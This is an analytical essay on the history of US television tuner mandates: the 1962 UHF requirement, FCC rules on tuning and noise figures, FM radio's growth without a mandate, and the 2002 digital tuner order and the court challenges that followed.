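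From the 1970s onwards, the effect of the UHF requirement is harder to isolate because cable also helped UHF stations. It delivered them without the weak reception viewers got from an indoor antenna, and often on a channel that was easier to tune. RAND's *Cable Television and UHF Broadcasting* predicted that cable would help UHF stations without a network "in a modest way through the 1970s". This help depended partly on another mandate. As the Federal Trade Commission explained, FCC rules required cable systems to carry all local television stations, so a UHF station did not have to persuade the cable company to include it.

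Krasnow lists several other reasons for UHF's recovery. VHF stations had become extremely expensive, advertisers could not always get airtime on them, and satellites made programmes cheaper to distribute. Some UHF stations found audiences for religious broadcasting or pay television. He thinks these changes mattered at least as much as any government action other than the tuner requirement, the one measure he considers clearly effective.

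### FM radio, without a mandate

FM radio had once stalled for the same reason as UHF, and in 1969 the FM broadcasters' association called for an all-channel radio law modelled on the television one. The Senate Commerce Committee's *All-channel radio receivers* (1974) records two days of hearings on such a bill. According to *R&R Gets it Wrong*, a post on a radio forum, the Senate passed the bill, which covered radios selling for more than $15, but the House never did.

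FM succeeded anyway. Industry figures in Billboard (1965) show that one FM receiver was sold for every nine radios in 1960, and that by 1964 one radio in four could receive FM. AM still had 70 per cent of the audience in 1973, but by 1985 FM had 70 per cent, according to *FCC Policy on AM Stereo Standards to Marketplace* (1988). That study attributes the reversal to FM's better sound, especially stereo, which FM had offered since 1961.

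This is good evidence that a new band does not always need a receiver mandate, but weaker evidence that UHF could have managed without one. An FM radio gave its owner better sound from the stations already on the air, so people had a reason to buy one before everybody else did. A UHF tuner offered more channels, but the picture was usually worse, and in many cities no stations were using them. Before 1962, FM's share of radio sales was also rising, while the share of new televisions with UHF tuners was falling.

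FM also spread slowly. It had been on the air since the 1940s and was still the minority service in 1973. If Congress had required FM tuners in the early 1960s, the shift to FM might have come some years sooner, but the public would have paid for many tuners it did not yet want.

### The long run

Krasnow reports that 66.3 per cent of UHF stations made a profit in 1979, up from 32 per cent in 1970. Nielsen counted 1,013 television stations of all kinds at the start of 1980 and found that 97 per cent of television homes could receive at least four. Fox, which began broadcasting as a fourth network in 1986, relied heavily on UHF stations, as did the Spanish-language networks Univision and Telemundo.

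The number of UHF stations had more than tripled by late 1981, and their profits had recovered by 1979, when most homes still relied on antennas. Without UHF tuners in those homes, there would have been fewer stations for cable to carry or for Fox to recruit. However, cable clearly made UHF stations more valuable to a national network, and some critics give it the credit for Fox. The law therefore probably deserves a large share of the credit for UHF's growth in the late 1960s and a smaller share for its success in the 1980s.

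The case for the requirement is weaker on cost. Webbink exaggerated the price of each new station, but he was right that the law made millions of people pay for a service they could not get, and right about the promise of cable. In TV Technology (2002), the engineer Mark Schubin wrote of the UHF rules, "It worked." He noted that the number of UHF stations had grown from 75 in 1960 to 1,006, and that 86 per cent of television households subscribed to cable, satellite or a similar service by June 2001. Most of those households had little use for the tuner that had helped the stations get started.

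Near-universal tuners did not put UHF on equal terms with VHF. A 1978 Senate report found that the 1962 Act had not achieved its intent and that UHF remained badly disadvantaged. Poor tuners were one suspected cause, but *UHF viewing and television channel selector type*, a statistical study of more than 3,800 sets, found no systematic link between the type of channel selector and how much UHF people watched. In the 1980s the FCC began counting only half of a UHF station's potential audience towards the limit on national station ownership. It voted to end that discount in 2016 because digital broadcasting had removed the justification, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Eliminates “UHF Discount” for National Television Ownership* (2016).

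## Making UHF reception usable, 1964–1982

From May 1964 every new American television could tune UHF, but many did it badly. The VHF knob clicked at each of its twelve channels, while the usual UHF control was a continuous dial like a radio's, and the viewer had to hunt for a station among seventy channels. Some sets came with a VHF antenna but none for UHF. The UHF tuner also added far more noise to the picture than the VHF tuner did, which viewers saw as "snow". A set with all three faults was legal if its tuner met a loose limit on noise.

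FCC chairman Newton Minow had warned that the All-Channel bill would allow poor UHF tuners. The version that passed the House in May 1962 required only that sets "be capable of receiving" every channel. Minow wrote to Senator Pastore on 11 May that a set could meet that requirement and still need an "inordinately strong" UHF signal to give a satisfactory picture. He argued that competition would ensure quality if buyers wanted UHF from the start, but that otherwise a few companies might fit a "mere token" UHF tuner to undercut their more conscientious rivals. The Senate responded by changing the bill to require that sets be capable of "adequately" receiving every channel. The D.C. Circuit later quoted much of Minow's letter in *Electronic Industries Association Consumer Electronics Group v. Federal Communications Commission* (1980), a case whose outcome depended on it.

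The 1962 Act stopped companies from undercutting competitors by leaving out the UHF tuner, but they could still do so by fitting a cheap one. Many buyers lived where there was no UHF station. Suppose a company sold a million sets a year and saved $2 on each UHF tuner. It could keep the $2 million or cut its prices, and most of its customers would never notice the worse reception. UHF stations bore the loss, because their more distant viewers got an unwatchable picture.

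FCC Commissioner James Quello similarly wrote in January 1978 that manufacturers had put their effort into cutting costs and had little incentive to do serious research on noise. Most viewers, he added, did not know anything was wrong with their UHF tuner, though they might notice more snow than on VHF.

Better tuners were available early. Television Digest's *Detent-Type UHF Tuner from Mallory* (1963) described a UHF tuner with click stops, or detents, due to go into production early the next year. The owner tuned in each local station once and tightened a screw, and after that the knob clicked into place there. Mallory claimed it would cost about the same as an ordinary continuous tuner. In *A 70-channel detented UHF tuner*, Walding (1964), an engineer at another parts company, credited the new law with a "great stimulus" to UHF tuner design. So the law encouraged work on better tuners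 but did not require set makers to use them.

### Click stops and antennas

In February 1970 the FCC ordered manufacturers to make UHF as easy to tune as VHF. The order covered 10 per cent of models in 1971, 40 per cent in 1972, 70 per cent in 1973 and all of them in 1974. The version of the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2006) requires a set's UHF and VHF tuning systems to give "approximately the same degree of tuning accuracy" with about the same effort. A set with a click-stop VHF knob had to have a click-stop UHF knob as well.

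The rule applied even to very small production runs. In 1973 Advent, which made a large-screen projection television, asked for a waiver to combine a click-stop VHF tuner with a continuous UHF one. According to the FCC (1973), the waiver would have covered at most 1,000 sets, and none made after 15 February 1974.

A 1976 order required any set sold with a VHF antenna to come with a UHF antenna as well. If the manufacturer attached the VHF antenna to the set, it had to attach the UHF antenna too.

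Both orders used a television's own VHF tuner as the standard for its UHF tuner. That made compliance easy to check, and the FCC did not have to predict how tuners would develop. If a company gave its VHF tuner a better control, it had to improve the UHF control too. A company could in theory have complied by making VHF harder to tune, but its customers would have noticed at once.

It is unclear whether easier tuning led people to watch more UHF. The FCC's 1981 study, *UHF viewing and television channel selector type*, found no link, but since 1974 every new model had been required to have UHF tuning comparable to its VHF tuning. The study is therefore probably better for comparing electronic selectors with mechanical ones than for comparing click stops with the old dials.

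### What two decibels are worth

The noise figure was harder to regulate. An antenna delivers some unavoidable thermal noise along with the station's signal, and the tuner's own circuits add more. The noise figure compares the total with the thermal part, in decibels (dB):

noise figure = 10 × log₁₀(total noise ÷ thermal noise)

A tuner that doubles the noise has a noise figure of 3 dB. The scale is logarithmic, so each further 3 dB doubles the noise and each 10 dB multiplies it by ten.

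A watchable picture needs a signal that exceeds the noise by a certain ratio, so if the noise falls, the weakest usable signal falls in the same proportion. Total noise is about 25 times the thermal noise at a noise figure of 14 dB, and about 16 times at 12 dB. Cutting the noise figure from 14 dB to 12 dB therefore lets a set work with 63 per cent of the signal power it needed before.

| Noise figure | Total noise (thermal noise = 1) | Weakest usable signal (14 dB = 100) |
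|---|---|---|
| 18 dB (first UHF limit) | 63 | 251 |
| 14 dB | 25 | 100 |
| 12 dB | 16 | 63 |
| 10 dB | 10 | 40 |
| 7 dB (typical VHF tuner) | 5 | 20 |

A station would have had to raise its transmitter power by 58 per cent to give the same help to a viewer with a 14 dB set. If signal power falls with the fourth power of distance, a common approximation over flat ground, the same picture would reach only about 12 per cent farther and cover about 26 per cent more area. Hills and buildings would change those figures, and a quieter tuner does not reduce interference from other stations.

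The FCC also estimated what viewers would see, using a six-step scale from "unusable" to "excellent". It estimated that about a third of viewers would notice a one-step improvement if the noise figure fell by 4 dB, and that the average viewer would notice one at 6 dB. These estimates imply that most viewers would not have noticed a 2 dB cut by itself. Such a cut mattered most to homes where the picture was barely watchable. The D.C. Circuit equated the 4 dB cut with doubling a station's power, but doubling corresponds to 3 dB, and 4 dB is an increase of about two and a half times.

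### From 18 dB towards 12

The first noise limit, 18 dB, applied to the worst set a manufacturer produced. In August 1975 the Council for UHF Broadcasting, a broadcasters' group, asked the FCC to lower it to 14 dB within six months, 12 dB within eighteen and 10 dB within thirty. The council pointed out that European tuners were already quieter and blamed American manufacturers for competing on price instead of UHF performance.

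The manufacturers answered that European tuners let in a broad range of frequencies, whereas American ones used a narrower circuit to keep out other stations. This ability to reject unwanted signals, called selectivity, mattered more in the United States, where seventy UHF channels sat close together. The FCC already kept certain combinations of channels apart, under restrictions known as "taboos", because ordinary sets could not separate them. If a lower noise figure made selectivity worse, viewers who already had a good picture might lose it, and the FCC would find it harder to relax the taboos and fit in more stations.

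In August 1978 the FCC adopted a noise limit of 14 dB, effective October 1979 for new models and October 1981 for all sets. It then lowered the limit to 12 dB, effective October 1982 for new models and October 1984 for all sets. The later dates for all sets reflected the industry's three-year redesign cycle. The FCC also relaxed the test slightly, requiring 97.5 per cent of each model's sets to meet the limit on their worst channel. In *New UHF "Noise" Levels*, Quello called the action "long overdue" but no "leap to instant comparability".

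The FCC knew that manufacturers could not yet meet the 12 dB limit in ordinary production. It explained that manufacturers could achieve any two of a 12 dB noise figure, no extra interference and a reasonable cost, but not yet all three. FCC engineer Paul Fox warned that to reach 12 dB "we're really going to have to pull some rabbits out of the hat". Texas Instruments, which the FCC had hired to design a better receiver, had claimed that 10 dB was feasible with existing components, but at a hearing in May 1978 its representative recommended a less strict 14 dB.

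Commissioner Robert E. Lee, who had once wanted to move all television to UHF, voted against the 12 dB limit, calling it "wishful thinking". Chairman Charles Ferris supported it but admitted that the discussion concerned "elements of faith rather than fact".

### The court rejects a forecast

The manufacturers accepted the 14 dB limit but challenged the 12 dB limit. In 1980 the D.C. Circuit ruled for them, two to one. Judge Tamm's majority opinion relied mainly on how the word "adequately" had entered the Act. The original bill would have let the FCC set "minimum performance standards" for televisions. Critics feared that the agency would dictate colour, screen size or speakers, and the House removed the phrase. The Senate added "adequately" only after Minow promised that the FCC would avoid "extreme or unreasonable" specifications and choose standards close to the performance of the average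 television then on the market.

The majority thought the FCC could still tighten its limit after 1962 as tuners improved, because the House committee had referred to "the normal state of receiver development at the time". But the FCC could not set a limit that existing technology did not allow. The limit had to be commercially feasible and compatible with the FCC's other rules for broadcasting and receivers, so it could not be based only on the best tuner ever built.

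The FCC's own order showed that its case failed that test. The agency had written that going below 14 dB without losing selectivity would take "significant new engineering work". It had identified two possible improvements, quieter transistors and better connections from the back of the set to the tuner, but could not say that they would be enough by 1982. The court replied to Ferris, "This faith is not enough," and vacated the 12 dB limit.

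Judge Patricia Wald, dissenting, thought Congress had left the meaning of "adequately" to the FCC. The House committee had wanted buyers to get "comparable reception" from UHF and VHF, and had called a set that failed to perform as intended "a fraud on the public". She saw no reason the FCC could not require improvements that manufacturers could make with reasonable effort. Otherwise, she wrote, the agency could do nothing if the industry stopped improving its sets.

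Wald also argued that 12 dB was within reach. A 1977 FCC memorandum reported that 169 of 621 sets examined, or 27 per cent, had a maximum noise figure of 12 dB or less, and some European models routinely met that level. Because the FCC had no selectivity standard at the time, she doubted that a noise limit could exceed the agency's powers by making selectivity worse. The agency had also promised to reconsider the timetable if the improvements did not arrive. Finally, she noted that in 1978 Congress had given the FCC $750,000 to help UHF reach parity with VHF, and that the Senate committee behind the money wanted a plan with target dates, including dates for reducing noise.

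The 169 sets show that some sets were quiet enough, but not that a manufacturer could get 97.5 per cent of every model below 12 dB without more interference or a much higher price. An FCC official had told the commissioners that Texas Instruments had never supplied a device that met 12 dB. The gap between laboratory results and factory products was familiar. The *Advanced technology UHF receiver study*, which reported tests on an experimental television, described the set as a device of laboratory interest and not a prototype for consumer sets.

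Wald's better argument was that the majority judged the limit by the tuners of 1978, though it would not bind any set before October 1982. Whether a set built in 1984 met the "normal state of receiver development" would have depended on the technology of 1984. But manufacturers had to design those sets years earlier, and if the forecast proved wrong, they would depend on the FCC to change its mind. Ferris had said that once the standard was final, "There aren't going to be any waivers." The majority also had the stronger reading of the legislative history, since the Senate had accepted the word "adequately" relying on Minow's promise about sets already on the market.

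### Twelve decibels without a mandate

The ruling left the FCC free to try again once tuners had improved. In *UHF Noise Figure*, a statement of 18 November 1982 joined by two other commissioners, Quello (1982) argued that they had improved. The FCC's Office of Science and Technology had concluded that about 60 per cent of manufacturers, with about 80 per cent of the market, would already comply with a 12 dB limit. He believed that the manufacturers had shown 12 dB to be "well within" the state of the art, and that the FCC had been right in 1978.

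The forecast looks good in hindsight, at least for noise. Quello did not say whether the quieter sets had kept their selectivity, which had been the main worry in 1978. How much the FCC contributed is also unclear. The 12 dB order stood for about two years before the court vacated it, long enough for companies with a three-year design cycle to start work, and the 14 dB limit still pressed manufacturers to reduce noise. Quello claimed that the market had been almost indifferent to noise until the FCC acted, but in 1978 he had written that advances in semiconductors were gradually lowering the noise figure. Four-fifths of the market reached 12 dB without a binding limit at that level, so the court's decision probably did most viewers little harm.

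Opponents asked why the FCC needed a rule that most sets already met. Quello replied that the same argument would justify abolishing speed limits. He said a limit would stop manufacturers from slipping back, and that buyers could not protect themselves because reception in a showroom might be very different from reception at home. Opponents also objected that nobody would notice 2 dB. He answered that the full reduction from 18 dB was 6 dB, equivalent to a fourfold increase in transmitter power. That was a fair defence of the whole programme, but 4 of the 6 dB had come from the earlier cut to 14 dB, which nobody was proposing to reverse. The new limit would have helped mainly people who bought the fifth of sets that did not already meet it.

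Some opponents suggested a relative limit instead, under which a set would pass if its UHF noise figure was within, say, 2 dB of its VHF figure. This resembled the tuning rule, but Quello pointed out that a manufacturer could comply by making its VHF tuner worse, without improving UHF reception. Few customers would have noticed, because VHF signals were usually strong enough to hide some extra noise.

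The FCC's *UHF Television Receiver Noise Figures* records that the staff was told to propose cutting the maximum noise figure from 14 dB to 12 dB. But according to the FCC's *Filing of UHF Noise Figure Performance Measurements* (1995), the limit was still 14 dB thirteen years after Quello's statement. Cable had meanwhile reduced the need for a stricter limit because, as the Second Circuit observed in *Malrite T. V. of New York v. Federal Communications Commission* (1981), cable subscribers could not tell a UHF signal from a VHF one.

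### Putting a number on "adequately"

A 1964 set with a poor tuner could receive UHF channels, but in many homes the reception was not usable. The word "adequately" in the Act gave the FCC a legal basis for addressing this, but it was too vague to test sets against. The agency had to choose a quantity to measure, a limit, and the share of sets that could miss it. Manufacturers could still let unmeasured qualities get worse. For example, they could meet the noise limit by giving up selectivity, for which there was no limit.

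Manufacturers tested their own sets for noise and for years had to file the results for each new model with the FCC. Their trade association asked the agency to drop the filings and was the only party to comment on the proposal. The FCC's *UHF Noise Figure Performance Measurements* (1996) ended the filings as "obsolete and burdensome" but kept the noise limit. After that, the FCC relied on the companies' own records and tests, backed by random checks.

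A regulator's statute determines whether it can set a limit that current products don't meet. The D.C. Circuit read the Act as not allowing this, and noted that Congress could change the FCC's authority if it wanted the agency to force new technology. Manufacturers therefore partly controlled how strict their own regulation could become. If none of them developed a quieter tuner, the FCC could not require one. A company that developed one gave the agency evidence for a tighter limit on every manufacturer, which might have suited that company if its rivals found the limit harder to meet.

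The FCC was later reluctant to set standards of this kind. In its first review of the move to digital television, begun in March 2000, it declined to set technical performance standards for digital sets, according to the FCC's *Radio and television broadcasting*. In May 2007 it also closed a general inquiry into how well radio receivers should resist interference. The FCC said in *Interference Immunity Performance Specifications for Radio Receivers* (2007) that the record was out of date and that it could consider such standards for particular frequency bands or services.

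## The digital tuner order and the court challenge, 1997–2003

Although the FCC had grown wary of setting performance standards, on 8 August 2002 it again used the 1962 Act, this time to require new televisions to receive digital broadcasts, which by then reached most of the country. Nearly every set in use could tune to the channels that carried these broadcasts but could not convert the digital signals into a picture.

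### What a digital set has to do

Since the 1940s, American stations had broadcast in an analog format called NTSC. The strength of the transmitted wave varied with the brightness along each line of the picture. A television set selected a channel, recovered those variations and used them almost directly to drive the screen.

A digital station sends a stream of numbers instead. Under ATSC 1.0, the standard the FCC adopted in 1996, the signal jumps between eight levels nearly 11 million times a second, and each level stands for three bits. The set first demodulates this signal by working out which level the station sent at each instant. To do so, it must lock on to the station's timing and cancel echoes from hills and buildings. It then repairs errors. ATSC (2003), the industry body behind the standard, has the station add 20 check bytes to every 187 bytes of data, enough for the set to correct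 up to ten damaged bytes in each block.

After that the set must decompress the picture and sound. High-definition video with frames of 1,920 by 1,080 dots, at 30 frames a second and an average of 12 bits a dot, comes to about 746 million bits a second, but a television channel 6 megahertz (MHz) wide carries only about 19 million. The station therefore leaves out detail that viewers hardly notice and sends most frames only as differences from earlier or later ones. The set has to hold some frames in memory and rebuild the others from them.

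An analog set could tune to a digital station, which used an ordinary VHF or UHF channel, but could not decode the signal. It displayed the digital data as brightness, which looked something like snow. Its owner needed a converter box to decode the signal and pass an analog version to the set. The FCC's *Second Report and Order and Second Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2002) records an objection from Thomson, the leading television maker in the United States, that the UHF rule had only extended a set's tuning range, whereas digital reception was a new technology with many more components and chips. The "digital tuner" in this dispute was the whole receiving chain, which the FCC (2005) later described as a tuner, an MPEG decoder, processing capability and memory.

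### Why the government wanted analog television to end

A digital station could send up to four programmes, or one in high definition, in the 6 MHz that an analog station needed for one. The government also wanted some of the frequencies back. Roberts explained in the 2003 court ruling that television occupied more than 400 MHz, enough for 68 channels, but analog stations interfered with one another so easily that only a few of them were usable in any one area. Digital stations could use neighbouring channels, so television would fit into much less spectrum.

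The Telecommunications Act of 1996 limited the first digital licences to existing broadcasters, on condition that each eventually gave back one of its two channels. The FCC's order on the transition, *Advanced Television Systems* (1997), set 2006 as the target for ending analog service, and Congress then wrote 31 December 2006 into law. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), the government planned to auction the returned channels for commercial services such as broadband or use them for public safety communications.

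Congress let a station keep its analog channel past the deadline if 15 per cent or more of the television households in its market could not receive digital broadcasts. A household counted as able to receive them if it had a digital set, a converter box, or a cable or satellite service that carried them.

The exception protected viewers, but it also let them delay the change. A household with an old set lost little by waiting, because analog broadcasts would continue as long as enough of its neighbours waited too. Americans were still buying 25 million analog sets a year. FCC chairman Michael Powell said the buyers did not know their sets came with "a government-mandated expiration date".

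### From trusting the market to a mandate

In 1992 the FCC concluded that the 1962 Act did not oblige it to require sets to receive both analog and digital broadcasts, and it worried about the cost to consumers. When the question came up again before the 1997 order, the broadcaster New World and public television's representatives asked the FCC to set a date after which every new set would have to receive digital signals. Manufacturers replied that people would still want analog sets for cable, satellite and video recorders. The FCC agreed with the manufacturers and declined to limit the sale of analog-only sets. It also put off deciding whether such sets should carry a warning label.

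The FCC was stricter with stations, setting deadlines for them to build digital transmitters. Network affiliates in the largest markets had the earliest deadlines, and the FCC promised to review progress every two years. By mid-2002 almost a third of stations were broadcasting digitally, and their signals reached more than 86 per cent of the nation.

Hardly anyone could watch digital broadcasts. The manufacturers' trade body, the Consumer Electronics Association (CEA), reported 2001 sales of 128,845 separate digital tuner boxes and 70,295 sets with a digital tuner inside. Together these were enough to equip 0.2 per cent of the country's 105 million television homes. A box usually cost $500 or more. That year people also bought more than 1.3 million "DTV-ready" screens, which could display a digital picture but not receive one from an antenna.

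Digital tuner sales alone would not have met the 2006 deadline. Even if sales had doubled every year after 2001, Americans would have bought about 12.5 million tuners by the end of 2006, enough for 12 per cent of homes.

In January 2001 the FCC asked for comments on a tuner requirement. In April 2002 Powell tried a voluntary plan instead. Thomson and Zenith eventually offered to phase in digital tuners, but the industry as a whole did not. TWICE, a consumer electronics trade magazine, reported that senior members of both parties in Congress were pressing Powell to speed up the transition. In August the FCC voted three to one for a mandate, starting with the largest sets in July 2004 and extending to 13-inch sets by July 2007. According to the official summary in the Federal Register, the FCC acted because manufacturers were not voluntarily adding digital reception fast enough to meet the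 2006 date.

### How far it was the UHF problem again

The FCC quoted the Senate committee's 1962 account of a "vicious cycle" stifling UHF, and argued that digital television faced a similar one, with buyers waiting for attractive programmes and stations waiting for an audience. The broadcasters' associations also revived the old argument that no manufacturer would add the tuner before its competitors did.

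That argument was as good in 2002 as it had been forty years earlier. The comparison works less well for the stations. In the 1950s, a UHF station without viewers lost money and often closed. A digital station in 2002 was the second channel of a business that already had an analog audience, and the FCC required it to be on the air. Low adoption of digital receivers threatened to delay the return of the spectrum, but not to end digital television.

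The planned end of analog broadcasting also gave the FCC a reason it had lacked in 1962 to mandate tuners. A VHF-only set bought in 1963 kept receiving VHF for as long as it lasted, but an analog set bought in 2003 might stop receiving broadcasts within a few years. Until then, its owner might be among the 15 per cent who were holding up the switch. Choosing the cheaper set could therefore also delay whoever was waiting to use the frequencies.

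It is harder to say whether people wanted digital broadcasts. The FCC took the sales of 1.3 million digital-ready screens as a sign that they did but lacked the equipment. CEA thought these buyers wanted better pictures from DVDs and satellite. The buyers had paid extra for a good screen, yet most had evidently not bought a tuner, which rather favours CEA's view. But if the FCC was right, few people would also have bought a tuner while there was little to watch with it. Poor tuner sales therefore fit both explanations, as with UHF in the 1950s.

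### Do "all frequencies" include digital signals?

On 11 October 2002, the day the order appeared in the Federal Register, CEA asked the D.C. Circuit to overturn it. The court ruled for the FCC on 28 October 2003. John Roberts, later Chief Justice of the United States, wrote the opinion, and neither of the other two judges dissented.

CEA argued that Congress had written "all frequencies" into the 1962 Act only to put UHF on a par with VHF. It conceded that the Act, read on its own, appeared to cover all broadcast signals, but complained that the FCC was relying almost entirely on a literal reading. Roberts called this "not the most damning criticism when it comes to statutory interpretation". Congress had used broader language than the UHF problem required, and the court took this as a sign that Congress wanted the law to apply broadly.

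CEA had more specific arguments, most of which it had already put to the FCC:

- Digital television did not exist in 1962. The FCC answered that courts routinely apply old laws to new technology, and that a digital station still uses a frequency.
- A set can receive a frequency without being able to display everything broadcast on it. The FCC called this reading "absurd", because the Act speaks of receiving channels "adequately".
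- Congress had mentioned "new video technology" in its later laws on captions and programme blocking, but not in the 1962 Act. The FCC replied that those laws came 28 and 34 years later, and that they obliged it to keep its rules up to date, whereas the 1962 Act left the choice to the agency.
- Congress had recently considered a digital tuner requirement twice without passing one. The court said that Congress might have done nothing because it believed the FCC already had the power.

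CEA's best point was the difference between a frequency and a format, since an analog set could select a digital station's frequency. But a set that selects a channel and shows snow does not receive it "adequately" in any ordinary sense, and on CEA's reading a manufacturer could have met the UHF rule with a tuner that produced no picture. The court also easily distinguished its own 1980 decision against the FCC, which had concerned better reception of signals that sets could already receive.

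At the time, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended the practice in 2024, in an opinion that Roberts also wrote. The judges in the tuner case would probably have ruled the same way without deference, because they thought the plain words of the Act favoured the FCC.

The FCC also chooses the broadcasting standard, so under the ruling it could gain the authority to require a new kind of decoder by authorising a new kind of signal on the television channels. But that authority covered only reception. In *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2005), the same court struck down FCC rules on what sets could do with a programme after receiving it.

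### A shortage of tuners or of buyers?

CEA next argued that the FCC was solving a problem that did not exist. Shops already sold 17 models of separate digital tuner and 23 models of television with one built in, so anyone who wanted digital broadcasts could receive them.

The court replied that CEA had misunderstood the problem, which was "the reluctance of the public to buy" digital tuners rather than a lack of tuners on sale. Roberts wrote that the FCC was "not crying wolf", since so few homes had tuners that the country was plainly not on course to complete the digital transition by 2006.

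Low sales of digital tuners would usually suggest that consumers did not think them worth the price. At the hearing in September, Chief Judge Douglas Ginsburg remarked that there was clearly "no demand for this", according to Next TV's *DTV Tuner Rules Go to Court Workout*. The FCC replied that the price was high because sales were low. If every manufacturer had to include the tuner, it argued, mass production would make it cheap, and the larger audience would give stations a reason to make better digital programmes.

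But the order was never likely to complete the transition by 2006. Arthur D. Little, consultants hired by the broadcasters, predicted that digital tuners would reach 8.5 per cent penetration by 2006 without a mandate and 65 per cent with a phased one. Even 65 per cent was short of the 85 per cent threshold, and it looks optimistic. If digital tuners had spread at the pace of UHF tuners in the 1960s, a rule covering every set sold from January 2004 would have equipped only about a third of homes by the end of 2006, and the FCC's rule would not cover smaller sets until July 2007. The court asked only whether the mandate was a reasonable way to speed up the transition, and it was.

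### Making cable homes pay

About 85 per cent of households subscribed to cable or satellite, and CEA thought it irrational to make them buy a tuner for an antenna they did not use. Its lawyer, Jonathan Nadler, told the judges that Congress could not have meant people to pay for useless technology "just so the commission can count them".

He had noticed that the 15 per cent test counted a household as ready for digital television if it owned a digital set, even if nobody ever connected an antenna to it. The mandate could therefore bring the end of analog closer by putting unused tuners in cable homes. But the count still had some meaning, since those homes could still have watched local stations if they gave up cable.

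Ginsburg answered Nadler's complaint about fairness by comparing the tuner rule to workplace safety rules, which make everyone pay for ladders that only a few clumsy people need. Making the same point in its written opinion, the court said Congress had already assumed in the 1962 Act that the FCC might make people pay for features they did not want. Congress had ordered the change to digital regardless of market demand, and an agency could shift costs from one group to another to carry out that order. Anyone who did not want to pay could buy a screen without any broadcast tuner, which the rule did not cover.

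The court also accepted that cable homes would benefit from the tuners they paid for. Cable and satellite companies carried few digital broadcasts at the time, so some subscribers might need an antenna to see them. Of the 81 million sets that relied on an antenna, 34.5 million were in homes that paid for cable or satellite, typically as a second set in another room.

Powell mocked CEA for suggesting that people who wanted digital broadcasts should buy a separate box. He said a box cost $500, compared with CEA's own figure of $200 for a tuner inside the set. This comparison ignored how many people would need a box. About 30 per cent of sets in use relied on an antenna. If the same share of new sets did, then at those prices, putting a tuner in every set would cost $20,000 per hundred sold, while buying boxes for only the thirty that needed them would cost $15,000.

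The gap in cost would narrow as prices fell. With tuners at $50 to $75, the hundred tuners would cost $5,000 to $7,500, while thirty boxes at the $218 that Arthur D. Little forecast for 2006 would cost about $6,500. The two policies would have cost roughly the same, but different people would have paid. A study for the broadcasters found that homes without cable or satellite were more likely to have low incomes, and these homes would have borne much more of the cost under CEA's plan. That is a reasonable argument for spreading the cost. Still, consumer groups in Florida and Massachusetts opposed the mandate because they feared it would hurt poor households.

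Commissioner Kevin Martin, who cast the only vote against the order, objected to its timing. He thought that if the FCC also settled a national standard for connecting televisions to digital cable, manufacturers could add both cable and broadcast reception to sets for about the price of the broadcast tuner alone. Then 70 per cent of households would benefit directly, instead of only the 15 per cent without cable or satellite.

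Another advantage of Martin's plan was that many markets might have passed the test with very few new tuners if cable and satellite services had carried every local digital station in a form that subscribers could watch. Households whose cable or satellite service carried digital broadcasts counted as ready, and the two services together served about 85 per cent of homes nationally. The FCC replied that carriage was still voluntary and that the agency could make progress on tuners without waiting for the cable negotiations. It adopted cable compatibility rules in September 2003, too late to affect the court's decision.

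### What would a tuner cost?

The dispute over cost was mainly about how quickly it would fall. The table gives the main estimates the FCC had in August 2002 of how much digital reception would add to the price of a television.

| Source of the estimate | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| CEA | $200 | $200 "for the foreseeable future" |
| Thomson | about $250, before the retail markup | about $75 by 2007–2008 |
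| Motorola | about $200 | about $50 by 2006 |
| Arthur D. Little, for broadcasters | $169–180 | $15–16 by 2006 |
| Zenith | no figure | about the same as an analog tuner by 2007 |

If the price of a tuner stayed at $200, buyers of 25 million sets a year would pay $5 billion, and CEA's president, Gary Shapiro, would have been right to speak of a "multibillion dollar annual TV tax". The lower forecasts of $75 and $16 implied annual totals of about $1.9 billion and $400 million. CEA said that $200 would raise the price of most 21- to 27-inch sets by 67 to 85 per cent, which implies that they cost between about $235 and $300. The smallest sets, which made up 40 per cent of sales, would double or triple in price.

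The FCC dismissed CEA's forecast as unsupported and accepted that the Arthur D. Little study might have flaws. CEA's economists had pointed out that the study ignored the sales manufacturers would lose when prices rose, and assumed that a huge increase in volume would immediately bring savings. That left manufacturers' figures, which the FCC found to be "within an acceptable range". The FCC put no dollar value on getting the spectrum back sooner, so it is hard to know what figures it would have rejected.

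Roberts wrote that this analysis was "hardly a model of thorough consideration". He upheld it anyway, because judges reviewing an agency's forecast ask only whether it considered the relevant factors and avoided an obvious error. The FCC had years of evidence that electronics became cheaper as production grew. CEA had offered no evidence that digital tuners would be an exception, and had not questioned the motives of the companies that disagreed.

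Motorola and Zenith could have benefited from a mandate. Motorola was promoting its own digital receiver module, and TWICE reported that Zenith held a patent that would earn it royalties on tuners. According to the opinion, three manufacturers predicted $50 to $75, but the FCC's order gives only two such figures, from Motorola and Thomson. Zenith had predicted almost no extra cost. Thomson's estimate deserves the most weight, because the company had opposed a mandate earlier in the proceeding and had little reason to understate its cost. The estimate also implied a steep fall in price, since an initial $250 plus Thomson's usual 25 per cent markup would be more than $300 at retail.

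Powell cited the 1962 Act as a precedent. Manufacturers had warned then that UHF tuners would raise the price of a set by 14 per cent, but prices fell. This shows that the industry could be too pessimistic, not that the tuner added nothing to the price, since sets without one might have become even cheaper.

CEA was right that the FCC had not examined the costs closely, but its case depended on tuner prices not falling. The court denied CEA's petition eight months before the first deadline.

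## Phasing in digital tuners and ending analog broadcasts, 2004–2009

The FCC's order *Review of the Commission's Rules and Policies* (2002) phased in the digital tuner requirement over three years, starting on 1 July 2004 with half of each company's largest televisions. In 2005 the FCC moved some of the later deadlines earlier. The table shows what share of each company's new sets needed a digital tuner under the original and revised schedules.

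| Type of set | 2002 schedule | Final schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 36 inches and over | 50% from July 2004, all from July 2005 | unchanged |
| 25 to 35 inches | 50% from July 2005, all from July 2006 | 50% from July 2005, all from March 2006 |
| 13 to 24 inches | all from July 2007 | all from March 2007 |
| Video and DVD recorders with a broadcast tuner | all from July 2007 | all from March 2007 |
| Under 13 inches | not covered | all from March 2007 |

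The percentages applied to the number of sets a company made or imported, so it could not comply by listing many digital models and selling few of them. A screen and a separate digital tuner counted as a digital set if the company sold them together for a single price.

### Why the largest sets came first

In 2002 a digital tuner added about $200 to the price of a television, which was a tenth of the price of a $2,000 set but would have doubled the price of a $200 one. The FCC began with sets of 36 inches and over because they cost the most and made up the smallest part of the market. Most of the digital sets already on sale were also that large. Zenith had told the agency that big sets were getting $100 to $800 cheaper every year, so buyers might see no increase. Each deadline in the original schedule fell on 1 July, when manufacturers usually introduced new models.

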